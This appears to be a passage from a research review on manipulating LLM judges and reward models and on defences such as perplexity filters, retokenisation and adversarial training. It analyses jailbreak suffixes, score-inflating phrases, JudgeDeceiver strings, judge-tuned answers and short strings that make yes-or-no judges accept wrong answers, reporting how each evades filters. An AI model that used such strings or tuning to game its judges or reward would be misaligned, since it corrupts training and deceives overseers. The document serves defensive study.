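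This simplicity is also a weakness, because a bigram model measures only how commonly each token follows the one before it, not whether the sentence makes sense. It would give a good score to a meaningless string of familiar pairs, whereas a neural model that uses the whole context might not.

### Token search under the limit

Boreiko and colleagues first applied the limit to attacks built without it, and the token-search attacks almost stopped working. For GCG, a token-search attack that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, the paper reports an average success rate of 9%, but its figures for the individual models average only about 1%. These first results agree with the detection results of 2023.

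They then adapted the attacks to produce text that stayed under the limit. GCG succeeded 28% of the time without the limit and 24% with it. The success rate of another attack, PRS (prompt with random search), fell from 89% to 82%. Both did better under the limit than attacks in which a language model writes the jailbreak, even though those attacks produce more natural text.

The n-gram results support the common summary that perplexity filters stop token-search attacks and miss fluent ones, but only for attackers who don't know about the filter or don't bother to adapt. Once attackers adapted, token search lost little effectiveness and remained the stronger method. The 49 out of 50 attacks that NVIDIA's filter catches were unadapted, as were the strings behind the detection rates for Gemini 1.5. The same limit applies to Pratap and colleagues' 2026 audit, which describes a filter's failure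 to flag fluent jailbreaks as a "deployment failure rather than a design failure" because the filter works on the attacks it was built for.

In 2023 Jain and colleagues found that an adapted search lost most of its effectiveness. Several differences could explain why the later result is so much worse for the defender. The n-gram limit rejects only one clean text in a thousand, whereas the windowed filter of 2023 flagged almost 9% of ordinary instructions, and a stricter limit leaves the attacker less room. Bigrams also measure fluency more crudely than a neural model does. The attacks changed too. PRS combines its search with a long prompt written by a person, which passes as normal English and may account for much of its success. GCG is the better comparison with 2023, and although its numbers are smaller, it still lost only a modest amount of effectiveness.

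A defender could tighten the limit, at the cost of rejecting more clean text.

The ranking of attacks may not carry over to debate. In these tests, unnatural token sequences overcame refusals better than model-written text did, but a debater doesn't have to overcome refusals. A debater would produce something like a GCG suffix only if training happened to teach it to or if someone else supplied the string. The attacks that did worse in the n-gram comparison are closer to what a debater would write, and they might do much better against a judge whose role involves being persuaded.

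## A perplexity detector in front of a scoring judge

An attacker facing a judge only needs a better score, whereas jailbreaks and injected instructions aim to make a model do something it should refuse or ignore. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) found that appending phrases of one to four words, learned on a small model, to almost any text could inflate the scores other judges gave it, though not on every task. They then tried to detect the phrases by perplexity.

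They chose detection partly because the other defences had drawbacks. Some defences paraphrase a text, or make several altered copies and combine the model's responses to them. Both methods change the text's fluency and style, which are part of what the judge is supposed to score. Retraining the judge on known attacks is expensive and can make it worse at its ordinary work. A detector leaves the text unchanged and only controls whether the judge sees it.

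### What the detector flagged

The texts came from two standard collections for testing automatic scoring. SummEval has 100 passages with 16 machine-written summaries each, and TopicalChat has 60 dialogues with six machine-written responses each. Raina and colleagues learned the phrases on a fifth of each collection and tested the detector on the remaining 1,280 summaries and 288 responses. They tested each text once unchanged and once with the phrase added at the end, so half of the texts in each test were manipulated.

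The reference model was the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. It computed log-perplexity over the whole of each text rather than over windows of it.

The test covered eight phrases of two or four words each. Each phrase targeted either the overall score or a more specific one, which was factual consistency for summaries and continuity for dialogues. For each phrase, Raina and colleagues moved the threshold through its whole range and plotted precision (the share of flags that are correct) against recall (the detection rate). At the lowest threshold the detector flags everything, so recall is 100% and precision is 50%.

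They then reported the point on each curve with the best F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last column below is not in their paper, but it follows from the precision and recall because the two halves of each test are the same size:

| Target and length of phrase | Precision | Detection rate | Best F1 | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, consistency, 2 words | 63.5% | 79.4% | 70.6% | 46% |
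| Summaries, consistency, 4 words | 67.9% | 81.9% | 74.2% | 39% |
| Summaries, overall, 2 words | 53.9% | 98.8% | 69.6% | 85% |
| Summaries, overall, 4 words | 64.7% | 81.3% | 72.0% | 44% |
| Dialogues, continuity, 2 words | 66.2% | 84.4% | 81.7% | 43% |
| Dialogues, continuity, 4 words | 74.8% | 79.5% | 77.1% | 27% |
| Dialogues, overall, 2 words | 75.2% | 78.8% | 76.9% | 26% |
| Dialogues, overall, 4 words | 78.5% | 85.1% | 81.7% | 23% |

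The F1 score for the two-word continuity phrase must be wrong. Its precision and recall give 74.2%, not 81.7%. The last row also has 81.7%, so this is probably a copying error.

With that correction, the four-word phrase is easier to detect than the two-word phrase in all four pairs, as the dilution formula predicts. Suppose a 60-token summary averages 3 nats per token. Adding two tokens at 10 nats each raises the average by 0.23 nats, and adding four raises it by 0.44. Clean summaries probably differ by more than that, so many manipulated summaries have lower perplexity than some clean ones. Dilution may also explain the better results on dialogues, if the responses were shorter than the summaries and the phrase therefore made up more of the text.

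Even in the best case, a filter that blocked every text the detector flagged would block nearly a quarter of clean texts, as the last column shows. For such a filter, it is hard to accept Raina and colleagues' description of perplexity as "fairly effective" at separating clean from manipulated text. An F1 of about 70% is only slightly better than the 66.7% a detector would score by flagging every text in this test. Against the two-word phrase aimed at overall summary quality, the detector came close to flagging every text.

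### What F1 leaves out when manipulation is rare

Part of the trouble comes from choosing the threshold by F1. The same measure can be written as

F1 = 2 × caught / (flagged + manipulated)

where each term is a number of texts. Flagging one more text adds one to the bottom of the fraction, and adds two to the top if the text turns out to be manipulated. The extra flag therefore raises the expected F1 whenever the chance of manipulation is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.72, that means any text with more than a 36% chance of being manipulated. The threshold with the best F1 will flag texts that are more likely clean than not, and in a test where half the texts are manipulated, a lot of ordinary writing can reach 36%.

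The detector's flags are much less reliable when manipulation is rare. Suppose ten texts in a thousand carry the four-word phrase from the last row of the table, and the threshold stays the same. The detector catches eight or nine of them, but it also flags about 231 of the 990 clean texts. Fewer than 4% of its flags are correct, and the F1 falls from 0.82 to 0.07 solely because manipulated texts are rarer. Against the two-word phrase for overall summary quality, 1.2% of flags would be correct, compared with 1% for texts picked at random.

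An operator in that position would raise the threshold and accept more misses. The best F1 doesn't show how many more, but the detection rate at a fixed filter false positive rate does. Google DeepMind reported that measure for Gemini.

The figures are also somewhat optimistic because each threshold was the one that worked best for a particular phrase on the test texts themselves. Someone protecting a judge has to choose a single threshold without knowing the phrase.

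### Scoring one text or comparing two

Raina and colleagues concluded that changing the judge's task is an effective defence against the most threatening attacks. They tested two kinds of judging. In absolute scoring, the judge gives each text a mark from 1 to 5. In pairwise judging, it sees two texts and picks the better one, and the experimenters average its verdicts over both orders. They learned separate phrases for each kind on FlanT5-xl, a model with three billion parameters, and measured how far each phrase moved a text up the ranking. Without a phrase, the average rank is 8.5 among 16 summaries and 3.5 among six responses, and 1 is the best possible. The results for four-word phrases were:

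| Target | Absolute score, before and after | Rank after, absolute | Chance of winning a pair, before and after | Rank after, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 1.03 | 50% → 51.3% | 7.96 |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 1.71 | 50% → 57.1% | 6.32 |
| Dialogues, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 1.07 | 50% → 53.9% | 3.16 |
| Dialogues, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 1.86 | 50% → 54.1% | 3.12 |

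(The paper's appendix gives the same absolute scores for GPT-3.5 on dialogue continuity, so one of the two sets is probably misplaced.)

Under absolute scoring, a single phrase put almost any summary at the top, but hardly any phrase did the same under pairwise judging. Raina and colleagues suggest this is because a phrase has to work against every possible rival text, which is harder than pushing one score towards 5. Judging each pair in both orders makes the attack harder still, because the same phrase has to make the judge answer "first" in one order and "second" in the other.

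They checked the effect of order by learning new phrases for a text that stayed in the same position. In first position, one word raised the chance of winning from 41.5% to 50.0%. In second position, four words raised it from 58.5% to 62.6%. These gains are still modest, so the double judging explains little of the difference, and the main cause is unclear.

The result is encouraging for debate, because a debate judge compares two sides. But even the small pairwise effects could matter in training. Kenton and colleagues rewarded each side with its share of the judge's votes. Under that reward, raising a side's chance of winning each vote from 50% to 57% increases its average reward by 0.07 per debate. Training can reinforce a consistent advantage of that size.

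Other work suggests the opposite for readable manipulation. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that judges tend to favour but that don't improve the answer. This flipped pairwise preferences in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. When two answers are of similar quality, an appealing but irrelevant feature may be the most visible difference between them, and it can decide the comparison. Debaters trained from the same model might often produce answers this close in quality.

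Judges can be inconsistent on close pairs even without an attacker. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) covers two small OpenAI models used as judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The average scores of two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and neither difference was statistically significant. When the same judges had to choose between the answers, they still picked winners, and on many questions with almost equal scores, the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated.

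A stronger judge benefited more from comparing answers directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67% of pairs tied. When asked to compare two answers, it almost always chose one, and its choices reflected real differences that the ties had hidden. This suggests that pairwise judging makes a capable judge more accurate, but the experiment involved no manipulation, so it doesn't show how easily an adversarial string could change the judge's choice in close cases.

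### Optimised injections and a comparison of defences

A stronger attack also weakens the case for pairwise judging as a defence. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 studies, including one from 2024 that introduced JudgeDeceiver. This attack adds an optimised string to one of several candidate answers so that the judge will select that answer, whatever the others are and wherever it appears in the list. Its average success rates on four open models were between 89% and 99%, compared with roughly 40% for the best hand-written injection. Strings optimised on Llama 3 8B also succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4.

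The attack succeeded even though these judges were choosing among answers. The protection that Raina and colleagues found may depend on their attack being weak, since it used only a few words from an English word list. JudgeDeceiver optimises its string for several goals at once, including low perplexity under a language model.

The JudgeDeceiver study tested a perplexity filter on the whole text, a windowed perplexity filter that scores short stretches separately, and known-answer detection. Known-answer detection gives a model the suspect text along with an instruction to repeat a secret word. If the model fails to repeat it, the text has probably overridden the instruction. A survey by Al Masoud and colleagues reports that the three detectors missed between 40% and 100% of the attacks. A table in the same survey lists miss rates of 70% or more for known-answer and perplexity defences.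 The two statements would agree if the lower figures came from the windowed filter, but the survey does not break the range down. It also gives no false positive rates for the detectors, so it is unclear how many clean answers they would have rejected.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) makes a broader comparison of 15 attacks, seven defences and 12 judges, using a test framework called RobustJudge. The two most effective defences were retokenisation, which splits the text into different tokens before the judge reads it, and a detector that uses a language model to look for signs of manipulation.

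Neither retokenisation nor the model-based detector is a perplexity filter, and both have drawbacks. Retokenisation rejects nothing, so it has no false positive rate, but Al Masoud and colleagues note that it harms the judge's performance on clean inputs. Raina and colleagues had ruled out defences that alter the text for a similar reason. The model-based detector takes a lot of computation because it runs another large model on every text.

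### Why the results differ

Raina and colleagues' own figures imply that their perplexity detector flagged between 23% and 85% of clean texts, so it was already weak in 2024, and the later failures don't show a decline. They reached a favourable conclusion mainly because they summarised the trade-off with F1.

The JudgeDeceiver result looks worse for a different reason. Raina and colleagues' detector missed between 1% and 21% of the phrases, but its thresholds were low enough to flag much of the clean text too. A detector allowed fewer false alarms would miss more, even if it separated the two kinds of text equally well. Without the false positive rates, JudgeDeceiver's miss rates of 40% to 100% cannot be compared directly with the 1% to 21%.

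The attacks also differed in how much improbable text they produced. Raina and colleagues searched for words that raised the score, regardless of how naturally they followed the text. The resulting phrases were odd but very short, which limited their effect on the average perplexity over the whole text. JudgeDeceiver's search penalised improbable strings, which partly explains its low detection rates. In PAIR, one of the strongest attacks in the RobustJudge tests, a language model writes and revises the manipulation. The Combined Attack, another of the strongest, stacks several hand-written tricks. Neither selects a string token by token, so much of their text can be ordinary language.

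Raina and colleagues acknowledged that an adaptive attacker might get past perplexity detection, but they did not test one. Their figures are best read as a filter's performance against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

The choice of reference model can change the results too. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), which tests an attack against a perplexity filter, sets a threshold for each of four models so that 90% of the same 5,000 clean requests from chat users pass. The thresholds were 245 for Mistral 7B, 304 for Llama 3 70B, 378 for Llama 3 8B and 536 for Qwen2.5 7B. Using Qwen's threshold with Mistral would therefore more than double the allowed perplexity, and using Mistral's with Qwen would cut it by more than half.

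The age of the judges matters less for detection than it might seem, because a filter with a separate reference model gives a string the same score whichever judge it protects. A different judge does change which strings work, and therefore which ones an attacker would choose. In a 2024 study by Raina and colleagues, a four-word phrase for overall summary quality raised Llama 2 7B's average score from 3.74 to 4.44, but lowered Mistral 7B's from 1.92 to 1.83 and GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52.

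Later studies tested somewhat newer judges. In the RobustJudge tests, PAIR and the Combined Attack succeeded about 70% of the time on GPT-4o, and the Combined Attack succeeded every time on three open models, Openchat-3.5, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In another study in the survey, injections succeeded 50 to 68% of the time on open models (Gemma 3 4B and 27B, and Llama 3.2 3B) and 27 to 44% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A committee of seven different models cut the success rate to between 10% and 19%, and Al Masoud and colleagues consider it the strongest mitigation in that study.

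Training a model specifically to judge may also help. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* found JudgeLM-13B, a model fine-tuned for judging, to be robust among open judges. Raina and colleagues had a similar result with UniEval, a smaller system fine-tuned to score summaries. A four-word phrase meant to raise its overall score instead worsened the summaries' average rank from 8.5 to 11.9. Neither model is a hardened judge, since both were trained to judge in general, not to reject known attack strings.

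Commercial defences have not solved the problem either. Conventional attacks failed against PAI-Judge, Alibaba's judging service, but in the RobustJudge tests a combination of techniques raised its average subscores from about 1.5 to over 6. GPT-5, the most recent judge in these comparisons, was not tested with an attack or a filter.

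## Fluent answers tuned to a judge's preferences

The phrases that Raina and colleagues tested and JudgeDeceiver's strings were both added to finished answers, so a filter had a distinct stretch of text to find. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki and colleagues trained a model to steer another model's answers towards what a judge rewards. Each answer is therefore ordinary prose throughout, with nothing added afterwards.

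The detection tests used answers from Command R7B, a small Cohere model, to the 160 questions of MT-Bench, which range from creative writing to mathematics. A larger Cohere model, Command R+, scored each answer from 1 to 10, and tuning raised the average score from 7.29 to 7.93. Three judges not used in the training also scored the tuned answers higher, by 0.49 points for GPT-3.5, 0.31 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.42 for Claude Haiku.

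The gains were less certain when the judge had to compare answers, as it would in a debate. On Arena-Hard, a comparison benchmark scored out of 100, tuning added 3.5 points with Command R+ as the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, it added 1.2 points, which is within the variation between runs.

### What the filter flagged and what people noticed

Alazraki and colleagues compared the tuned answers with five simpler manipulations of untuned answers. They padded answers with redundant text, added a claim that 60 to 90% of people would give the answer the highest rating, or cited an invented book. In a fourth manipulation, the judge saw the original answer, a request to polish it, and the polished result. The fifth used Raina and colleagues' four-word phrase for raising the overall score of dialogue responses.

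The filter used ten-token windows, as Jain and colleagues' filter did, and a threshold that flagged at most 5% of untouched answers.

For the human test, 16 annotators with expertise in machine learning labelled 400 answers as attacked or not attacked. The sample contained equal numbers of each kind, or about 57 of each. The results for both tests, with the judge's marks alongside, were:

| Answers | Judge's average mark | Share the filter flagged | Share people labelled as attacked |
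|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 7.29 | at most 5% | 12% |
| Padded | 7.31 | 9% | 49% |
| With a claim of popularity | 7.32 | 7% | 100% |
| With an invented citation | 7.40 | 12% | 96% |
| With the four-word phrase | 7.41 | 96% | 97% |
| Original plus polished version | 7.61 | 34% | 95% |
| Tuned | 7.93 | 10% | 14% |

The filter's results matched human judgments for the four-word phrase. Raina and colleagues' whole-text detector had caught 85% of dialogue responses with such a phrase, but at a threshold that also flagged about 23% of clean ones. Windowing, which limits dilution, probably explains much of the improvement. The two experiments also used different texts and possibly different reference models, since Alazraki and colleagues don't name theirs, and these differences may have helped.

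The annotators and the filter disagreed most about the claim of popularity, which every annotator who saw it noticed and the filter almost always missed. A sentence saying that most people like an answer is made of predictable words, so no window has unusually high perplexity. A person sees at once that the sentence praises the answer instead of answering the question. The invented citations show the same pattern, even though surnames and page numbers are hard to predict. A threshold high enough to pass most of the code and mathematics in MT-Bench may also pass a book reference.

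The filter did somewhat better on answers that included a polished version, but part of this may be due to length. These texts contain two answers, so they have roughly twice as many windows. If each answer alone had a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, the pair would have nearly a 10% chance, without counting the request between them.

For the stock additions, the annotators learned from their instructions the exact form of the citation and that the phrase would come at the end of the answer. For tuned answers, they learned only that a specially tuned prompt had guided the model, which gave them nothing visible to look for. The rates of 95 to 100% therefore come from readers who knew what to look for, and unprepared readers might notice less.

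Even these prepared readers labelled 14% of tuned answers as attacked, compared with 12% of untouched ones, a difference of about one answer in a sample of this size. Chance could easily hide a real difference of ten percentage points, so the test shows that people find the tuned answers hard to spot but doesn't rule out that they can sometimes do it.

The result is also less clear-cut than the paper's phrase "virtually undetectable" suggests, because the filter flagged tuned answers at least twice as often as untouched ones. If the experimenters ran it once on each of the 160 answers, it flagged about 16 tuned answers and at most eight untouched ones, a gap that chance or a difference in answer length could explain. They conclude that tuning doesn't raise perplexity, but they report results at only one threshold and don't show how perplexity was distributed in either group.

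Still, the filter did little to stop the most effective manipulation. It missed 90% of the tuned answers, and tuning raised Command R+'s average mark by 0.64 points. The phrase it did catch raised that average by only 0.12 points and lowered the marks from the other three judges.

### Why a threshold cannot separate overlapping groups

If the highest-window perplexities of tuned and untouched answers have the same distribution, any threshold will flag the same share of each group. A filter that catches half the tuned answers, for example, will also reject half the untouched ones. Moving the threshold changes how many answers the filter rejects, but the filter still does no better than rejecting that many at random.

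If the distributions overlap only partly, the limit depends on the total variation distance between them. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, defines this as the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any one event. "The score is above the threshold" is one such event, so at every threshold

detection rate − filter false positive rate ≤ D

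where D is the distance between the two distributions of scores. It is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the matching limit on errors. When both kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible average error is ½(1 − D). Schnell studies how to tell human writing from machine writing, but the formula holds for any two sources. When D is 0, even the best detector is wrong half the time.

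For the tuned answers, the single published threshold gives a gap of at least five percentage points, so D is at least 0.05 in this sample. A rough calculation suggests that this might help little. If the scores in both groups followed normal curves of equal width, rates of 5% and 10% would put the curves about 0.36 standard deviations apart. The best threshold would then catch 57% of the tuned answers and flag 43% of the untouched ones. The real curves may have other shapes, and measuring their overlap would require the missing distributions.

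There is some reason to expect a lot of overlap between the answers a judge prefers and the answers a perplexity filter lets through. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared to measure how much each judge's choice depended on its own perplexity for the two answers. Four of six older open models, and all the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models tested, favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. Training against such a judge may therefore push perplexity down, away from a filter's threshold.

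Later work suggests that this pull is limited. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compares answers in different languages and finds correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity. Squaring these shows that the difference accounts for about 9 to 16% of the variation in preferences. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that judges still favour their own outputs within the quarter of outputs that have the lowest perplexity for each judge, though the effect was clear on a coding test and very small on a health test. A judge's preferences therefore depend partly on factors that perplexity doesn't measure, and an answer could be tuned to those factors without becoming more or less probable.

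An answer's average perplexity can also fall while its peak rises, so a single formula may still cause a windowed filter to flag a tuned answer that reads smoothly overall.

Very different answers can have the same perplexity, because perplexity reduces each answer to a single number. Overlapping perplexities therefore do not prove that the texts are indistinguishable. Schnell writes that a cruder score "may lose separation but cannot create it". A better score might recover some of the information that perplexity discards.

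*ReMoDetect* (2024) builds detectors from reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer, and uses them to tell machine-written text from human writing. On GPT-4 text in a biomedical test, one of these detectors had an AUROC of 96.1%, against 85.0% for Fast-DetectGPT, which uses token probabilities. Finding tuned answers is harder. In Alazraki and colleagues' tests, both the tuned and the untouched answers came from a model already trained to please people, so they might look the same to such a detector.

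An auditor could also examine many answers from the same source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that, given enough independent samples, the best detector can tell two distributions apart unless they are identical. Suppose a filter's true flag rate is 5% for untouched answers and 10% for tuned ones. In 400 answers, it would flag about 20 from an untouched model and about 40 from a tuned one, and either count would seldom cross 30 by chance. The auditor would need to know the normal flag rate for similar questions, and a high count would be evidence about the model as a whole but wouldn't show which answers to reject.

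### Manipulated, or merely better liked?

If tuning made the answers better, the judge would be right to give them higher marks, and a filter that let them through would be working properly. The tuned answers also gained with judges that weren't used in training, which could be because the answers were better or because the judges shared the same weakness.

Alazraki and colleagues checked the mathematics and reasoning answers against the correct results. Across all three models they tuned, accuracy was 45.9% without tuning and 44.2% with it. But the judge's average score for Command R7B's mathematics answers rose from 3.43 to 6.51, even though the judge had the correct answers.

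That subject alone accounts for about 60% of Command R7B's overall gain, and adding reasoning and coding brings the share to about 95%. Marks for writing and the humanities hardly changed, perhaps because they were already close to 9. The largest gains therefore came in subjects where a judge should have the firmest grounds for its marks. The pattern didn't hold for every model, as tuning lowered Llama 3.1 70B's mathematics mark from 7.48 to 7.23.

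In one printed example, the task is to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3. The untouched answer gives 7, and the tuned one gives 10 but sets out its working in numbered steps with headings. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the tidier layout alone may explain the higher marks, but they don't test this, for example by giving untouched answers the same headings.

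The accuracy figures combine several models and two subjects, so they could hide an improvement in Command R7B's mathematics. A second check makes a large improvement unlikely. Annotators who didn't know which answers were tuned rated Command R7B's answers in every subject, using the judge's scale:

| Answers | Poor | Fair | Good | Average human rating | Judge's average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
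| Untouched | 72 | 50 | 118 | 6.22 | 7.29 |
| Tuned | 73 | 54 | 113 | 6.24 | 7.93 |

People saw almost no difference in quality. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 1.00 for the judge's gain but none for the human ratings, so a small real improvement remains possible.

Judges that favour their own answers pose a similar problem, because those answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts trusted judgments from the judge's scores and treats the remainder as bias. Measured this way against the human ratings, Command R+ overrated untouched answers by 1.07 points and tuned ones by 1.69. Almost all of the tuned answers' gain in score is therefore credit that people would not have given.

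Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) prompts a model to look for flaws that high-scoring answers have and low-scoring ones lack. A flaw must clearly make the answer worse for its reader, so neutral differences in style don't count. By that test, the tuned answers probably aren't manipulation, because people rated them no lower than the untouched ones. They do fit the broader definition of judge hacking, in which a model gains reward through the judge's errors without doing the task better.

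The broader definition is more useful for debate. Clear headings in a wrong answer can help the wrong side if they win votes, even though they do no harm to a reader. The MT-Bench judge scored tuned mathematics answers too highly even when it was given the correct results, which a debate judge usually wouldn't have.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which an automated optimiser revised the prompt of an agent that looks for software defects, while a judge scored the agent's explanations. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser arrived at a prompt that made the agent open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The scores rose, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not improve.

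The developers had tuned that judge on 15 cases until it matched the human labels exactly in 80% of them. On the full set of 54 cases, it matched only 51.9%. High agreement with human labels on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the answers a judge scores higher are better.

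## Short ordinary strings that flip a yes-or-no judge

Many judges used to train models on mathematics receive a question, a model's answer and the correct result, and return only yes or no. That verdict is the model's whole reward. Short, natural-looking strings can make some of these judges accept wrong answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten such strings in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* and trained a judge to reject them. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) collected hundreds more in *AdvJudge-Zero* and used them to measure and repair the weakness.

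A hard question can't excuse these failures, because the judge has the correct result in front of it.

### Too probable for a filter

Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to measure the perplexity of their strings, Zhao's ten, and a set found by gradient-based search, the kind of method that produces optimised suffixes. The first two sets had perplexities between about 1 and 100, and the gradient-found strings had perplexities between a million and a hundred million. The thresholds in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* are all between 245 and 536, so a filter using any of them would block the gradient-found strings and pass the ordinary ones.

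That is an inference from the measurements, because Li and colleagues did not run a perplexity filter. Their ranges also cover only the most probable string in each set for each question. Even the most probable gradient-found strings had a perplexity of a million or more. Every question has at least one ordinary string that is easy to predict, but others in the set could have much higher perplexity, and the most probable string doesn't necessarily change the verdict.

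The reference model's input also included the question and a heading that announces an answer. A filter that scored the answer without this context would probably assign higher perplexity to a short fragment, as Alon and Kamfonas found with very short clean prompts. But it would then also flag short correct answers, such as a single number.

In a long argument, the ordinary strings would be harder still to find. The table below returns to the 200-token argument that averages 3 nats per token, and adds either five tokens with a perplexity of 100 or three tokens with a perplexity of a million. (The gradient-found strings were three tokens long.)

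| Added to the argument | Perplexity of the whole text | Perplexity of a ten-token window containing the string |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Five tokens at 100 | 21 | 45 |
| Three tokens at a million | 24 | 515 |

Measuring perplexity over windows detects the gradient-found string but does little to detect the ordinary one, even at the top of the reported range, because a window with a perplexity of 45 is unremarkable in clean text.

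### In place of an answer, or after one

Li and colleagues tested the strings in two settings. In the first, a string replaces the answer, so the judge sees no solution. They ran this test on six general-purpose judges and four question sets: MATH and AIME (competition problems), GSM8K (school arithmetic), and a collection covering many subjects. The wrong-answer acceptance rate was above 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and question set, and 69% and 79% in the other two. Zhao's ten strings averaged between 54% and 72% on three of the question sets and did about as well as the larger sets of strings on GSM8K.

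Those rates count a question as a failure if any string in the set works on it. For Llama 3.3 70B on MATH, the best single string worked on 32.7% of questions, the best 70 together on 71.0%, and all 936 on 99.85%. Across the judges and question sets, the median string worked on 30.3%. A model in training can try many strings, but once it settles on one, it succeeds only at that string's rate. For some judges, that rate is still high. One everyday word made Qwen3-30B accept 50% to 87% of wrong answers, depending on the question set.

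In the second setting, the string follows a wrong answer, which is closer to what a debater might do. Acceptance was much lower for most judges. The table averages the four question sets:

| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
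| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 6% | 0% |
| Master-RM | 6% | 0% |

(Omni-Judge is a specialised mathematics judge built on Llama 3 8B. Master-RM is the judge that Zhao and colleagues trained, and Qwen2.5-RLVR is a judge trained on the same data without their additions.)

Without a string, the judges accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers, so the strings account for nearly all of the acceptances in the second column. But the figures count an attack as successful if any of several hundred strings worked, and for most judges they are based on 50 questions per set. The wrong answers were very short, typically one sentence stating a false result. It is unknown how much a string would raise the acceptance rate for a page of plausible but mistaken algebra.

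In a debate, a string that replaces the whole argument is easier to handle than one added to a full argument. The opponent can point out that there is no argument, and a minimum length would block the string without any reference model, though it would not stop a string added to a full argument.

The weakness also affects judges that give scores. Li and colleagues took strings found on a small yes-or-no judge and tried them on a 70-billion-parameter model that marks answers from 1 to 5. Without a string, the model gave at least a 4 to 37.7% of a set of poor answers. With the best string of each length, that share averaged 80.9%. Part of the rise comes from picking the best strings after the test, but it is probably too large for selection alone to explain.

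### Cleaning the input and changing the prompt

Some of the strings contain things no honest answer needs, such as the markers that chat software places around a speaker's turn. Li and colleagues repeated their test without any string that contained a special marker, a speaker's role, a label for the answer or a word that announces a verdict. The wrong-answer acceptance rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% on Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% on Qwen3-30B, because ordinary text fooled that judge too.

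This test identifies which strings flip the judge's verdict. It doesn't measure how well a real defence would work, because the rule also discarded strings with common words such as "answer" and "yes", which a defence couldn't delete from honest solutions. When Li and colleagues stripped the special markers and tidied the spaces before Qwen3-30B read the text, its acceptance rate went from 96% to 97%. They don't report the same trial on Omni-Judge, where cleaning had a better chance of helping.

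Stripping chat markers from a debater's turn would still be sensible, since it wouldn't disadvantage an honest debater. A perplexity filter is poorly suited to this, because a program can look for the markers directly.

Zhao and colleagues asked the judge to reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. The average acceptance rate of their ten strings fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear which one made the smaller judge worse. Designs like that of Kenton and colleagues, whose judge votes eight times, may also be vulnerable. Repeated votes average out random errors, but if a string consistently misleads the judge, most of the votes will be wrong.

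Hiding the question worked much better on mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate dropped from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges tend to solve the problem themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A debate judge can't use this remedy, because it has no correct answer to compare with and can't follow the arguments without the question.

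### Training a judge to reject the strings

To build Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 answers that a larger model had graded. They then generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong. A first sentence usually introduces a solution without containing any of it. None of the ten test strings appeared among the fragments.

The 7-billion-parameter Master-RM accepted the test strings 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst combination of string and question set. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 0.8%, with a worst case of 5.4%. The smaller model still handled ordinary judging about as well as Qwen2.5-RLVR, scoring 94.5% against 95.0% on a standard test of judges and 84.4% against 82.5% on a harder version.

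Qwen2.5-RLVR is the right comparison for Master-RM because it shares the base model and the 160,000 graded answers. It accepted the strings 1.1% of the time, while the untrained base model accepted them 12.6% of the time, so most of the improvement came from training on ordinary graded answers. Adding the fragments to the training data helped most with the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The fragments made almost no difference on Li's much larger sets, where Master-RM accepted between 2.3% and 9.6% of wrong answers, depending on the question set, and Qwen2.5-RLVR accepted between 2.3% and 10.8%.

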